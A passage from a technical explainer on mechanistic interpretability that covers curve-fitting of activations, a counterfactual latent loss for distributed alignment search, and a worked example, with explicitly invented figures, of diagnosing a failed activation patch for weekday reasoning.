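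They also check the curve before any patching, by comparing distances along it with distances along the output curve described earlier. A good match suggests that the geometry of the activations corresponds to differences in the model's behaviour. The table shows how well distances along the output curve correlate with two kinds of distance between activations.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
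|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Distance along the curve matches better than straight-line distance in every task, but only slightly better for weekdays. The comparison is much stronger evidence of a curved variable for ages.

Fitting to natural activations protects against the overfitting that Sutter and colleagues describe, but it isn't enough to identify a variable, because the researcher still chooses how to group the activations and in what order to join the averages. If we joined the seven weekdays in alphabetical order, the curve would pass through the same seven averages, so every complete swap of one day for another would give the same result as in calendar order. We could detect the wrong order only by testing points between the averages, and for weekdays those points may not be natural.

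The edit is also wide, because the 64 principal components capture everything that distinguishes one weekday prompt from another. The curve groups activations by the final answer, so a successful edit shows that this site controls the answer, but not that the model kept a separate representation of the starting day. To test for one, the researcher would have to fit a curve to the starting day, replace only that curve's span, and use prompt pairs with different numbers of days.

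### The counterfactual latent loss

Another approach keeps the flat swap but trains it to land near natural activations. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss, which comes from earlier work by Grant. For each swap, the hypothesis gives the values that the variables should have afterwards. The researcher finds natural activations with exactly those values and averages them to get a target $h_{CL}$. The loss for the patched activation $\hat h$ is

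$$L_{CL} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h-h_{CL}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert\hat h\rVert\,\lVert h_{CL}\rVert}$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In one experiment, Grant and colleagues added this loss, with an adjustable weight, to the usual DAS objective on the 7-billion-parameter language model from the price task. At small weights, the patched activations moved closer to natural ones and IIA stayed about the same, so the swaps still worked.

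They also built a version that applies the loss only within the subspaces that DAS assigns to the variables, and used it without the DAS objective. They tested it on the synthetic two-by-five grid described earlier, with 16 extra noise dimensions and a small network trained to tell the ten points apart. On classes held out of the training, the results were:

| Training objective | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
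|---|---|---|
| Predicted outputs only | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The distance fell by more than three quarters while IIA stayed almost the same, so an experimenter couldn't have distinguished the two alignments by IIA alone. Grant and colleagues also split the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, then trained on one and tested on the other. Training with the counterfactual latent loss gave better results on the held-out group.

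The second version's training also never uses the predicted outputs, an advantage that may matter more than the smaller distance. IIA therefore tests the alignment instead of measuring how well training worked. If such a swap gives the predicted answers, the search could have found a hidden pathway only by chance.

Grant and colleagues have tested the second version of the loss only in simple synthetic settings. The loss reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and they stress that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways. The loss also needs natural activations for every combination of values that a swap might produce, and these activations may not exist.

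Curved variables add a problem that the grid doesn't have, because the target is an average, and the average of points on a curve can lie off the curve. If the hypothesis has a variable for "working day or weekend", the target for working days is the average of Monday to Friday, which lies at radius 0.36, well inside the idealised circle. The loss would then pull patched activations towards a point where no weekday lies. The loss works as intended only if the hypothesis separates values finely enough that each group is compact.

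### One failed patch, step by step

Suppose a researcher trains DAS to swap a single direction for the starting day, using pairs like "Two days from Monday is" and "Three days from Friday is". The model then gives the predicted answer for 30% of new pairs (an invented figure), compared with 14% for guessing among seven days.

1. **Sort the failures.** The answer stays the same in 25% of pairs and changes to some other day in 45%. The direction therefore carries something the model uses.
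2. **Replace the whole activation at the weekday token.** The model gives the predicted answer in 90% of pairs. The site carries the starting day, and it doesn't bring the source's number of days with it. If most answers had stayed the same, the researcher would have moved to another layer or token.
3. **Widen the swap.** Two directions give 78%, three give 79% and sixteen give 77%. The jump at two fits a circle, and most of the original failure came from the size of the subspace.
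4. **Match the context.** The two-dimensional swap still falls 12 points short of the whole activation. Taking the coordinates from the base sentence with only the day changed raises the score to 89%, so most of the gap came from copying the source's context.
5. **Measure the distances.** The two-dimensional swaps with matched context mostly lie within the range of held-out natural activations, and a third of the one-dimensional swaps lie outside it.
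6. **Run the controls.** On new sentence templates the two-dimensional swap scores 74%, and the same search on an untrained copy of the model scores 15%. The search can fail, and it doesn't depend much on the wording of the training prompts.

The model uses the starting day at this token, and the one-dimensional patch failed because representing the day takes two dimensions. If the score at step 3 had stayed near 30% until the swap covered most of the activation, the researcher could report only that they found no small linear subspace that isolates the day. It would be reasonable to call the day unused if replacing the whole activation failed at every layer and token, one at a time and together, while the same procedure worked for another variable that the model certainly uses.
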